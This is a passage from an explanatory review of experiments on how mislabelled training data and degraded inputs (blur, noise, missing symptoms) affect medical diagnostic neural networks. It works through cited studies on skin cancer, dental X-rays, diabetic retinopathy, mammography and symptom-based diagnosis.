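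The colon network's performance declined gradually instead. Pereira and Cordeiro attribute the difference to the size of the training sets, and the rule for estimating how many correctly labelled images a noisy set is equivalent to supports their explanation. At 40% noise, the 7,007 skin images are equivalent to about 280 correctly labelled ones, and the 89,996 colon images to about 3,600.

Pereira and Cordeiro also tried to reduce missed cancers by weighting malignant cases 20 times as heavily during training. On the skin images with 20% noise, this cut the number of cancers Co-teaching missed from 150 to about 85 but raised false alarms from 231 to about 424. On the colon images with 40% noise, specificity fell from 96.6% to 19.2%. They report the lowest cost for another method, UNICON, with this weighting. However, their results for UNICON and DivideMix are identical to three decimal places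 in several conditions, so the comparison between the two may contain an error.

The weighting can backfire because noise raises the scores of benign lesions, as in the earlier example of the clinic that would biopsy every lesion. A 20-to-1 weighting lowers an ideal learner's threshold to 1/21, or 4.8%. After training on noisy labels, the threshold would have to be 23% at 20% symmetric noise and 41% at 40% noise to have the same effect. Developers could avoid the problem without estimating the noise rate by choosing the threshold after training, using validation cases with correct labels.

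Pereira and Cordeiro tested only symmetric noise, and state that with two classes it is the same as asymmetric noise. The two are the same only if both classes have the same error rate. Training on an archive where 30% of cancers are labelled cancer-free, and no cancer-free cases are labelled cancer, biases a network towards missing disease. None of these experiments measured how well the methods handle such one-sided errors.

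## Experiments that train on doctors' own disagreeing labels

Artificial label noise usually affects images regardless of what they show, but doctors make mistakes more often on difficult images. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked labels from two public collections and disagreed most often about subtle findings such as pneumonia. In 40 of their 47 disagreements, one accepted the label while the other saw no abnormality or could not make it out. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays. All five agreed that atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, was present in 32 images and absent in 200, so they disagreed on more than half.

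A network can average out random labeling errors, but if doctors habitually label pale melanomas as moles, it learns to do the same. Brodley and Friedl warned that such mistakes count as correct when the test labels come from the same source.

### Dermatologists' votes against biopsies

In *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, Hekler and colleagues measured this effect with real mistakes. Each of the study's 804 lesions had both a biopsy result and a majority vote of dermatologists, and the two disagreed in 34% of cases. They used transfer learning to train one version of a network on the votes and another on the biopsies. They tested both versions on 384 of the lesions, always keeping the tested lesions out of training, and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows average accuracy.

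| Training labels | Tested against votes | Tested against biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsies | 64.5% | 73.8% |

A clinic that had only the votes would have measured an accuracy of 75.0% and would not have known that the network was right for only 64.2% of patients. Judged by the biopsies, the network trained on votes missed about 12 more of the 188 melanomas than the one trained on biopsies, and wrongly flagged 25 more of the 196 moles.

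The dermatologists' errors followed a pattern. On the 384 test lesions, the vote matched the biopsy 65.1% of the time. If the errors had been random, even a perfect diagnostician would be expected to agree with only 65.1% of the votes. The network agreed with 75.0%, so it must have learned some of the mistakes from the images.

All of the harm from training on votes fell on lesions that the dermatologists had misjudged. On the 250 lesions where vote and biopsy agreed, the network trained on votes was right about 80% of the time and the one trained on biopsies about 79%. On the other 134, the network trained on votes matched the vote 65% of the time, while the one trained on biopsies matched the biopsy 63% of the time.

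The sample was small, at 384 lesions. The published confidence intervals are at most 1.6 percentage points either way, but they reflect repeated training on the same lesions. The chance selection of those lesions adds a margin of four to five points. The 9.6-point gap between the two networks is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Hekler and colleagues also tested only one network design.

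Every lesion had also looked suspicious enough to biopsy. An archive with many obvious moles would have a lower share of wrong votes, so the average harm would probably be smaller. Junior dermatologists completed 92 of the 144 questionnaires, so a vote among specialists might have been more accurate.

### Consistent and inconsistent annotators

Büttner, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*, compared errors that every label shares with errors that vary between annotators. Two dentists had drawn accurate boxes around tartar on dental X-rays (1,746 according to the methods section, 2,584 according to the abstract). To simulate consistent errors, the researchers multiplied the area of every box by the same factor. To simulate inconsistent errors, they imitated three annotators by leaving a third of the boxes unchanged, enlarging a third and shrinking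 a third.

A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the labelled box was at least half of the total area the two covered. With accurate labels, the network scored 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. When every training box had twice the correct area, the score on accurate test labels fell to 0.24. However, when the test labels had the same error as the training labels, boxes up to 60 times too large did not significantly lower the score.

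The drop to 0.24 overstates the clinical harm. A box with the right centre and twice the right area has an overlap of exactly half with the correct box, so even a network that had learned the enlargement perfectly would be at the cut-off. In one example from Büttner and colleagues, the tartar still influenced the prediction when the training boxes were 100 times too large. The network had learned where the tartar was, as well as the annotators' habit of drawing large boxes.

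Inconsistent errors had the opposite effect on the test. When the test labels varied in the same way, performance fell significantly once the box areas deviated by 20%. When the test labels were accurate, it fell significantly only at 30%, and then only from 0.77 to 0.76. Noisy test labels can therefore hide the damage from consistent errors and exaggerate the damage from inconsistent ones, and a hospital without accurate labels cannot tell which is happening.

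In two studies from 2025, networks performed better than the labels suggested. In *Fluid and White Matter Suppression contrasts MRI improves Deep Learning detection*, a network learned to find multiple sclerosis lesions from one reader's markings. Its median score, which combines the share of lesions found with the share of detections that are correct, was 0.615 against that reader and 0.667 against an expert consensus. The reader's slips were probably too irregular for the network to learn. *Event-Level Identification of Sleep Apnea Using FMCW Radar* reports that a network's estimates of breathing pauses were sometimes more accurate than the physicians' labels it was trained on. Both results are consistent with the skin study, because a network can average out irregular slips while still learning the doctors' shared habits.

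Ding and colleagues used the pulse recordings described earlier, where the task was to separate good signals from bad ones. To imitate annotators' habits, they flipped between 10% and 50% of the training labels, either at random or in one direction. They then tested the classifiers on 2,683 recordings from 13 other patients. With 10% random flips, two deep networks reached about 97% accuracy, compared with 95% and 92% for two older methods. With 50% random flips, the deep networks reached 73% and 77%, which is weak evidence of robustness because answering "good" every time would score 70%.

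When about 10,000 labels were wrong, labeling bad recordings as good reduced accuracy by around nine percentage points more than either of the other patterns did. Only 30% of the recordings were bad, so 10,000 errors affected 42% of them, while the same number of errors in the other direction affected 18% of the good recordings. By the earlier formula, labeling bad recordings as good raises the decision point for "bad" to 86%, while labeling good recordings as bad raises the decision point for "good" to only 61%. Across all noise levels, however, the difference between the two directions was not statistically significant.

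Label noise also affected the confidence of one of the deep networks. When trained on the original labels, it gave almost every recording with a corrupted stretch a score near zero for "good". When trained with 10% of labels flipped, its scores for both clean and corrupted recordings spread over a much wider range, although its accuracy was still about 97%. A doctor who relied on the score itself would have been worse off. Because the flips were artificial and the task was to judge signal quality, the size of the effect may not carry over to diagnosis.

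### How many doctors should grade an eye photograph

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe, and refer patients with moderate or worse disease to a specialist. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues collected three to seven grades for each of 128,175 photographs and trained a network to find patients who needed referral. The network reached an AUC of 0.99 on two test sets where the majority decision of seven or eight ophthalmologists set each label.

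The ophthalmologists agreed much less about sick eyes than about healthy ones. In the larger test set, all eight agreed on 85.6% of the photographs that did not need referral but on only 19.6% of those that did.

Gulshan and colleagues then varied the number of grades per photograph. Extra grades for the training photographs did not improve the network, probably because individual errors largely cancel out over some 100,000 images. But when the test photographs had one grade each instead of an average of 4.5, the same network's measured specificity at 97% sensitivity was 36% lower. Wrong "sick" labels lower this figure so much because the network can then reach 97% sensitivity only by flagging many healthy eyes. The researchers recommend putting any extra grading effort into the test photographs.

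Adding more votes does not correct a mistake that most doctors make. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared voting with adjudication. In adjudication, three retina specialists graded photographs independently and then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The table uses this consensus as the reference standard for moderate or worse disease in 1,813 photographs.

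| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ophthalmologists | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Individual retina specialists | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Network | 97.1% | 92.3% |

The specialists' majority missed 25 of the 210 cases but raised only 10 false alarms among about 1,600 other photographs. Majority voting therefore left class-dependent label noise, which moves the decision point towards missing disease. These figures probably overstate the specialists' accuracy, since the same three people also set the consensus.

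Some of the errors had an identifiable cause that recurred. In 36% of the 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' majority and the consensus, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, or reported them where there were none. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust or a lens fault, which can put the same spot on many photographs and look like disease each time. A network can learn this kind of error, and adding more graders would not necessarily correct it.

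The choice of standard also changed how much each improvement to the network seemed to matter. The table gives AUCs for moderate or worse disease.

| Reference standard | 2016 network | Same design, sharper images | Final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

Sharper images alone accounted for about three quarters of the total improvement when measured against the majority vote, but only about two fifths when measured against the consensus. A developer who relied on the vote might therefore have stopped too early.

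Krause and colleagues used consensus labels for 3,737 photographs, 0.22% of the development set, to choose the settings of the final network. They credit this set with a substantial improvement. However, the final network was also trained on more photographs, used sharper images and had a newer design, so the experiment does not show how much the consensus labels contributed.

The final network detected 97.1% of cases although it had trained on ordinary grades, while individual doctors in the study missed about a quarter. As with other class-dependent noise, a lower threshold can recover missed cases, though here the network also gave 123 false alarms. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) found a similar difference in 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. Measured against adjudicated grades, the network had a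 sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for the human graders.

Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019), in *Reproduction study using public data*, tried to repeat the 2016 result with public photographs that had only one grade each. They got AUCs of 0.951 and 0.853 on two test sets, compared with 0.99 for the original. Single grades may explain part of the gap, but the training photographs and some settings also differed. In the test set with the lower AUC, the labels described the patient's worse eye, so some healthier eyes had the wrong grade. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of using one grader per photograph.

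Marking individual lesions is harder still. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, a 2026 study, on average more than a third of the lesions that one senior retina specialist marked were marked by neither of two colleagues. When they marked the same lesion, they disagreed on half of the pixels.

### Predicting which patients will divide doctors

If disagreement were pure chance, no network could predict it from a photograph. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, showed that a network can. They used retinal photographs with several grades each, and in more than 20% of the images the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed referral. One of their measures of disagreement is the probability that two grades drawn at random differ,

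1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₅²),

where each *p* is the share of doctors who chose that grade. If three of five doctors choose "moderate" and two choose "mild", the result is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48.

The usual approach is to train a network to predict the grades and then calculate the disagreement from its output. Raghu and colleagues prove that this gives a biased estimate when doctors have information that the network lacks. Suppose two equal-sized groups of patients have identical photographs, but their medical histories lead every doctor to call one group sick and the other healthy, so doctors never disagree about a patient. A network trained to predict the grades from the photographs alone predicts an even split, which gives a disagreement of 0.5. A network trained directly on the disagreement learns the correct value of zero.

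The direct method predicted disagreement with an AUC of 0.781, compared with 0.766 for the best version of the usual method. Raghu and colleagues also tested it on photographs that a panel of doctors had adjudicated. Among photographs that most individual doctors had called healthy, it reached an AUC of up to 0.846 for identifying those where the panel later disagreed. The network's ranking of photographs by how far the individual grades were from the panel's grade was about as accurate as a ranking based on five doctors' grades.

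A hospital could use such a network to decide which patients need a second opinion or which labels a panel should review. Like the filters described earlier, it would help little with mistakes that all the doctors make.

### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Averaging doctors' labels assumes that the doctors are estimating the same thing. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) instead trained a separate model on each doctor's labels. Eleven intensive-care consultants graded the same 60 cases from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. Each consultant's grades were used to train a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The researchers then ran the 11 models on 2,600 cases from an outside dataset, half from patients within an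 hour of leaving intensive care alive and half from patients within an hour of death.

The models' average agreement was 0.255, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement probably came from training on only 60 cases, because models trained on so few can differ even when their labels come from one source. A second set of grades from each consultant would have shown how much of the disagreement came from this, but the study had none.

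Two consultants' grades are better evidence of real differences in judgement. Each consultant graded consistently enough for a model trained on their grades to reproduce them well, but one gave the middle grade to 2 of the 60 cases and the other gave it to 22. The two models' agreement on the outside cases was only 0.27, so a hospital would get very different decisions depending on whose labels it chose.

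Majority voting did not solve the problem. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254, while a model trained on the vote of only the consultants whose grades were easiest to reproduce scored 0.438. Sylolypavan and colleagues recommend checking how learnable each expert's labels are before combining them. However, the score they used normally equals the share of cases classified correctly, and answering "A" for every patient would have scored 0.5, more than either model. The only correct answers in the test were also the two extreme grades, A for patients who left alive and E for those who died. The smaller group's model may have scored higher because that group used these grades more often, so the result only weakly supports selecting experts this way.

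### When agreement makes the test easier

Recent studies often train on labels that several readers agree on. In *GastroHUN an Endoscopy Dataset of Complete Systematic Screening Protocol for the Stomach* (2025), a network trained on labels that two junior specialists agreed on scored 87.1 out of 100, compared with 84.8 for the best network trained on one reader's labels, which used more images. When the test set included the images on which readers disagreed, the first network's agreement with any reader was at most 0.701, below the 0.790 between the two readers who agreed most.

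*Learning from multiple readings for axial spondyloarthritis classification of the sacroiliac joints* (Jamaludin, Windsor and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on MRI scans of the joints between the spine and pelvis. Two experts each read the scans three times without seeing their earlier answers. The networks' AUCs for five kinds of damage ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, and consensus labels gave the best results. The strictest consensus rule counted a label only if both experts gave it at all three readings. This rule removes many errors from the training data, but when applied to the test data it also removes the doubtful patients, so part of the improvement may come from an easier test.

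The researchers also adapted a method that keeps the disagreeing labels. The network predicts the probability that damage is present, and a separate table for each reader converts it into the probability that this reader would report damage. If a reader misses 20% of cases and never raises a false alarm, a predicted 90% probability of damage becomes a 72% probability that the reader reports it. Training compares the 72% with that reader's label, so the network does not have to copy the reader's tendency to miss disease. Such a table cannot represent a reader who misses only one unusual form of the disease.

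Readers may also agree because they work from the same information. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), people who took labels from written radiology reports agreed more with one another than with labels taken from the images. Their agreement therefore does not show that their labels describe what is visible in the X-ray.

A label can also be wrong when the network agrees with it. In *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling* (2026), experts reviewed 1,789 images of white blood cells on which a network and the existing label disagreed. They judged the label wrong in 54.5% of cases and the network wrong in 34.9%, and found the rest ambiguous. They also reviewed 1,954 training images on which the two agreed, and found 156 of the labels (8.0%) wrong. A review limited to disagreements would have missed these errors.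 The network may have memorised the wrong labels or learned a mistake that many of them shared.

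## Experiments that add noise to the patient's data

Researchers usually measure the effect of input noise, such as a photograph that is too dark or a missing test result, by training a network on good data and then testing it on data they have degraded in steps. They leave the labels unchanged and plot the network's accuracy against the severity of the noise.

*Automated severity scoring of atopic dermatitis patients by a deep neural network* describes networks that graded signs of eczema, such as redness, from photographs. The table shows how often one of them graded redness correctly as the researchers changed the images' brightness.

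| Change in brightness | Darker | Brighter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 20% | 89.0% | 86.6% |
| 40% | 68.5% | 62.0% |
| 60% | 42.0% | 42.6% |
| 80% | 27.5% | 31.8% |

When the researchers trained the network on images of every brightness level, its accuracy rose to over 86%. The dark and bright photographs therefore contained most of the information needed, but the original network had not learned to use it.

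Noise can lower accuracy by destroying information, which no network can recover, or by making images unlike those the network was trained on. Retraining on degraded images helps tell these causes apart, because it can correct only the second.

### What each kind of noise imitates

| Noise | Effect on the image | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds a separate random number, drawn from a bell curve, to each pixel | Electronic noise in a sensor |
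| Speckle | Multiplies each pixel by a random factor | Interfering echoes in ultrasound |
| Blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours | Movement or poor focus |
| Compression | Discards fine detail, often in square blocks | Saving or sending the image as a small file |
| Contrast or brightness change | Stretches, squeezes or shifts the brightness values | Lighting, exposure or machine settings |

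Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 typically changes pixels with a brightness of 20 and 200 by the same amount. Speckle of 10% changes them by about 2 and 20, so it affects bright tissue more. X-ray images also contain Poisson noise, because X-ray photons reach the detector at random. A count of 10,000 photons typically varies by 100, or 1%, while a count of 100 varies by 10, or 10%, so images taken with a low dose look grainier.

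Blur does more harm when the feature that matters for the diagnosis is small. Suppose a single pixel of brightness 200 lies on a background of 100, and blur replaces each pixel with the average of the three-by-three square around it. The bright pixel falls to 111 and almost disappears. A bright area 50 pixels wide keeps its brightness of 200 everywhere except near the edge.

Real faults can also occur together, so testing each one separately would underestimate the risk. Adding a second, independent noise of equal strength can more than triple how often an answer flips, according to the margin calculation described earlier.

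### Mammograms without their fine detail

In *Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening* (2020), Oleszkiewicz, Makino and colleagues tested two networks that read screening mammograms about as well as radiologists. The data came from a collection of 229,426 examinations. They trained both networks on unaltered images, then changed the test images in four ways. They removed the fine detail, removed the coarse detail, cut each image into 64 squares and shuffled them, or added strong Gaussian noise.

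They also compared each of the first three changes with Gaussian noise that altered the pixels by the same average amount. The table gives AUCs, and the "equal noise" figures are calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

| Test images | First network | Equal noise | Second network | Equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.83 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Fine detail removed | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
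| Coarse detail removed | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Squares shuffled | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 0.69 | – | 0.73 | – |

The size of a change to the pixels is a poor predictor of how much a network's performance drops. Removing fine detail lowered the second network's AUC by 0.04, while Gaussian noise of the same size lowered it by 0.14. Removing coarse detail lowered performance much more than equally large random noise did, and left both networks close to chance.

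The strong Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 1,600 on a brightness scale from 0 to 4,095, so the images would have been obviously faulty. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues say they chose these changes to test whether findings about everyday pictures also apply to mammograms, not for clinical realism.

Blurring an image removes fine detail. Even when the researchers also trained the second network on blurred images, its performance fell as the blur increased, so the fine detail must contain useful information. Blur hides microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer.

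Oleszkiewicz and colleagues therefore argue that a mammogram network should be somewhat sensitive to blur. If its answers stayed the same as the specks disappeared, it could not be using them. So a flat accuracy curve is not always a good sign. The safest response to a badly blurred mammogram is to take another image.

### Radiologists and networks on the same blurred images

Radiologists also miss specks that blur has erased, so it helps to know how much blur affects their readings. A follow-up, *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022), tested ten radiologists and networks of both designs on the same 720 examinations, using nine levels of blur from none to severe. The networks classified every examination at every level, but each radiologist read each examination only once, at a random level,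 because seeing one version could have influenced how they read another.

The researchers used a statistical model to fill in the readings that the radiologists had not made. The model adds four numbers, one each for the type of lesion, the examination, the reader and the effect of blur on that type of lesion. The logistic function converts the sum into the probability that the reader answers "cancer". For example, if the first three numbers add up to 1, the probability is 73% without blur, and a blur effect of −1 lowers it to 50%. Because each factor has its own number, the model can separate the effect of blur from the effects of a difficult examination or a cautious reader.

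For microcalcifications, blur made both radiologists and networks worse at separating cancers from other cases. The radiologists' performance declined steadily under mild blur and then levelled off, while the networks' performance held up under mild blur but kept declining under severe blur. For soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, blur hardly affected the radiologists but made the networks less confident and less accurate.

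After training on equally blurred images, the networks separated soft-tissue cancers from other cases about as well as before, but severe blur still reduced their performance on microcalcifications. This fits the averaging example, in which blur erases a speck but leaves a large bright area mostly intact. The original networks had relied on unnecessary fine detail in soft-tissue lesions.

Makino and colleagues call this detail spurious. Their results show that the networks can do without it, but not that it is unrelated to cancer.

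Seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the examinations. To find out where the detail used by the networks was, the researchers then blurred the inside of these regions, the outside, or the whole image. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring only the outside did about as much harm as blurring everything, so the networks were using fine detail from parts of the breast that the radiologists had not marked as suspicious.

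Makino and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on the borders of the lesions, while the radiologists relied on the bright areas inside them. Dense breast tissue often obscures these borders, so a network that relies on them could do worse in women with dense breasts. However, this explanation fits poorly with the results of blurring separate regions, because the border of a suspicious lesion should usually lie in or near the marked region.

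The finding that blur hardly affected the radiologists is also uncertain. The study included only 30 malignant soft-tissue cases, so the ten radiologists together made about 33 readings of them at each blur level. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

When the researchers analyzed the two types of lesion together, the radiologists and networks appeared to respond to blur in much the same way. A hospital that looked only at the overall accuracy curve would have missed the networks' weakness on soft-tissue lesions.

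### Repeated photographs of skin lesions

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, made much milder changes, rotating or flipping photographs of skin lesions and adjusting the brightness and contrast. The networks they tested matched dermatologists at telling melanomas from moles. The changes switched one network's answer for 16 of the 101 lesions (15.8%) in a set from a veterans' hospital. Across all the test sets, the altered images led to wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions.

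The predicted probability of melanoma changed by a median of only 1.4 percentage points. However, the network flagged a lesion when this probability exceeded 20.9%, so a rise of half a point was enough to flag a lesion that had been at 20.5%. The AUC hardly reflects this problem because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold.

Repeated photographs caused more inconsistency than the artificial changes. The hospital had several photographs of each of 79 lesions, and the network gave inconsistent answers for 24 of the lesions, or 30%. Some of the photographs may have differed in angle or magnification.

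The share of lesions with inconsistent answers also depends on the number of photographs. If each photograph has an independent 10% chance of switching the answer, the answers for two photographs will differ 18% of the time, and the answers for five will not all match 41% of the time. But the artificial test also gave each lesion many chances to switch, so it probably underestimated how much the answers would vary in a clinic.

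The network's confidence was also an unreliable sign of mistakes. On the hospital's photographs, Young and colleagues calculated an expected accuracy of 90.7% from the network's confidence but measured only 77.2%. A doctor who reviewed only the low-confidence cases would have missed some mistakes.

Maron, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, trained three common types of network to separate melanomas from moles and tested three remedies for unstable answers. One test set contained artificially altered images, such as rotated or zoomed versions, and the other captured natural variation with several real photographs of each lesion. All three types of network gave unstable answers on both sets.

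The first remedy added more altered images to the training data. The second, test-time augmentation, averages a network's scores for several altered copies of each test image. The third, anti-aliasing, smooths the data inside the network before the network reduces their resolution, so that moving the lesion by a pixel has less effect. All three made the answers more stable without reducing performance, but the improvement on the real photographs was minor.

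A likely reason is that altered copies of a photograph share its focus, camera angle and lighting. Lighting that misleads the network on one copy can mislead it on every copy, and averaging the scores then does not remove the error. Young and colleagues also tried test-time augmentation, which did not improve the AUC.

The same research group built a public benchmark, which Maron, Schlager and colleagues (2021) describe in *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*. It contains 319 images of biopsied lesions (194 melanomas and 125 moles). One altered version tests networks on poor-quality images, and another tests whether a network's answers stay the same after small changes to the images. The researchers keep the correct diagnoses secret and score the answers developers send them, which makes it harder to adjust a network to the test. All four networks they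 tried were susceptible to both kinds of change.

### Wrong and missing symptoms

A single wrong entry in a list of symptoms can change the diagnosis. In *Learning from the experts*, Ravuri, Kannan and colleagues (2018) studied such errors with simulated patients. Their simulator used an expert system, a program that contains doctors' estimates of how strongly each finding suggests each disease and how often patients with that disease have the finding. For each patient, the simulator chose a disease and drew findings according to these frequencies. The main dataset had 400,000 cases of 250 diseases.

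Without laboratory results, a network trained on these cases diagnosed 92% of new cases correctly, compared with 71% for the expert system and 82% for a probability calculation based on the same knowledge.

The researchers then corrupted 10% to 50% of the test cases by adding one to five common findings or removing one to five findings at random. The network's accuracy declined but stayed above that of the other two methods. A second version, trained with two extra common findings in every case, recovered much of the loss. In the worst condition they report, accuracy was 86.2%.

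This average may include many uncorrupted cases. If half were uncorrupted and the network still diagnosed 92% of those correctly, it diagnosed only about 80% of the corrupted ones correctly.

Ravuri and colleagues also tried adding findings at random, which greatly reduced the accuracy of every method. They give no figures because an added finding can make the original label wrong. In their example, a patient with a sore throat and a runny nose probably has a cold, but a patient who also cannot breathe may have a severe throat infection. Scoring against the original label could then count a correct answer as a mistake. This is a good reason to leave out the figures, but the published results therefore exclude some of the most dangerous input errors.

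Removing a whole category of findings did far more harm than removing a few at random. In the table, "signs" are what a doctor observes or measures, and "symptoms" are what the patient reports.

| Findings available | Probability calculation | Network |
|---|---|---|
| History, signs and symptoms | 82% | 92% |
| History and signs | 77% | 86% |
| Signs and symptoms | 71% | 82% |
| History and symptoms | 62% | 54% |
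| Symptoms only | 43% | 32% |

The network was more accurate when signs were available than when they were not. Someone who types symptoms into a website at home usually can't provide the signs a doctor would find, so the network would lose that advantage.

Laboratory results had a similar effect. A network trained with them diagnosed 99% of cases correctly when they were available but only 58% when they were missing. The accuracy of the network trained without them fell from 92% to 46% when the test cases included them. Even correct extra information can therefore act as noise for a network that was not trained with it.

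The simulated test patients followed the same rules as the training patients, which made the task easier than real diagnosis. When the researchers added real intensive-care records of seven diseases to the training data, the network correctly diagnosed only 63% of new cases of these diseases. They attributed this to errors in extracting the findings and diagnoses from the records, because accuracy rose to 99% when they used only two of the diseases. But those two were premature birth and bleeding around the brain, which are very easy to tell apart, so the higher figure is weak evidence for this explanation.

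In *Attention-based Multi-instance Neural Network for Medical Diagnosis*, Wang, Poon and colleagues (2019) added noise to the training records instead of the test records. They used 1,617 outpatient records labelled for a syndrome in traditional Chinese medicine and 3,927 records of schizophrenia patients labelled for relapse within three months. Their network uses attention, a method that learns how much weight to give each symptom in combination with the others. Its input includes only the symptoms present in a record, so missing symptoms don't need substitute values.

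In separate experiments, the researchers changed one to five symptoms in each training record, deleted one to five, or flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct and runs from 0 to 1. Without added noise, the network scored 0.38 for the syndrome and 0.26 for relapse, higher than all ten comparison methods. Changing symptoms had little effect on the network's scores, but as more labels were flipped, they eventually fell to about 0.2 for the syndrome and 0.1 for relapse.

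Calling every patient sick would produce these last scores. If a share *p* of the patients is sick, this rule has an F1 score of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). That is 0.20 for the syndrome, which 11.2% of patients had, and 0.11 for relapse, which 5.7% had. The network's original score for relapse was therefore not far above that of this useless rule.

The comparison also depends on the 50% threshold. Two of the other methods never correctly identified a sick patient at this threshold, so their F1 scores were zero before the researchers added any noise. Logistic regression had a higher AUC than the new network on both original datasets, about 0.76 compared with 0.70. The results therefore show that the network's F1 score stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed patients' symptoms, but not that the network was the best diagnostic method.

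Doctors and patients can also describe the same symptom in different words. The Chinese records sometimes contained both "sweat" and "perspiration", which a simple classifier treats as unrelated inputs. Wang and colleagues expected attention to link such terms. The network built by Ravuri and colleagues looks up each word in a table, so a misspelling such as "feever" would have no entry unless the designers provided one. Language models usually break unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, which helps them interpret misspellings, but the diagnosis may still change.

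### When training on noise misses more disease

Training on noisy inputs helped with dark eczema photographs, blurred images of soft-tissue lesions and extra symptoms. In each case, the data still contained enough information for a good diagnosis. Training on noisy inputs becomes risky when the noise has removed that information.

Suppose 30% of the lesions in a training set are malignant, and the noise is so severe that malignant and benign lesions look identical. An ideal learner gives every lesion a 30% probability of being malignant, so at a threshold of 50% it calls them all benign. It is right 70% of the time but misses every cancer. A network trained on clear images might instead guess at random on the noisy ones, with 50% accuracy and 50% sensitivity. Training on noise would then raise accuracy by 20 percentage points but reduce sensitivity to zero.

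Milder forms of this problem occur in practice. In breast ultrasound, training a network on images with the same noise as the test images has sometimes raised its accuracy but also made it miss a larger share of cancers. Developers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity at every noise level, before and after training on noisy images.

### Small losses in developers' own tests

Developers of new diagnostic networks now often include noise tests, and they tend to report small losses in performance. The network for retinal scans in *A spatial adaptive multi-scale ConvNeXt framework* had an accuracy of 98.39%, which changed by at most about 0.36 percentage points under Gaussian noise, blur and brightness changes. *A synergistic framework integrating global context and structural features* tests a network that locates lesions in breast ultrasound. The largest drop in its main detection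 measure was 1.47%, under blur.

Results like these depend heavily on how strong the noise is. The retina test used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is 5% of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common. The strong noise in the mammogram experiment was 39% of the range, so comparing the two results cannot show whether the newer network is more robust.

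Small losses in accuracy can also matter a great deal to patients. *Quantum-SpinalNet* presents a mammogram network with the following results.

| Test images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Cancers missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.8% | 95.1% | 4.9 |
| Low Gaussian noise | 92.6% | 94.3% | 5.7 |
| Medium Gaussian noise | 90.8% | 92.9% | 7.1 |
| Lower contrast | 91.2% | 93.4% | 6.6 |
| Lower resolution | 89.7% | 91.8% | 8.2 |

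The paper describes sensitivity as well maintained under minor changes, but lower resolution increased missed cancers by about two thirds, from 4.9 to 8.2 per 100.

In each of the three papers, the developers tested their own network and chose the noise. They had a reason to choose noise that the network could tolerate, so an independent test with fixed noise levels would be more convincing.

### Artificial noise and real faults

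The main objection to these experiments is that artificial noise may not resemble the faults that occur in clinics. Real errors often affect many pixels together. The badly adjusted camera described earlier is one example, and a moving patient, who blurs the image in one direction, is another. The skin studies support this objection. One network's answers changed more often across repeated photographs than under artificial alterations, and remedies that worked on artificial changes barely helped with real ones.

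Artificial noise nevertheless lets researchers identify the cause of a drop in performance. A network may do worse at a new hospital because of the scanner, the patients or the local labelling habits, but if it does worse after researchers blur the same images, the blur must be responsible. Makino and colleagues chose their blur mainly because they knew exactly what information it removed. They also expect their results to apply to the motion blur that occurs in real mammography, but their evidence for this comes from everyday pictures.

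Artificial noise also makes large experiments possible, since collecting real images with carefully graded faults for every comparison would be impractical. *Wavelet-Enhanced CNN for Breast Ultrasound Classification Under Speckle Noise* (Onjun, Sritarapipat and Kaennakham, 2026) reports 108 experiments comparing network designs and training settings at three levels of simulated speckle.

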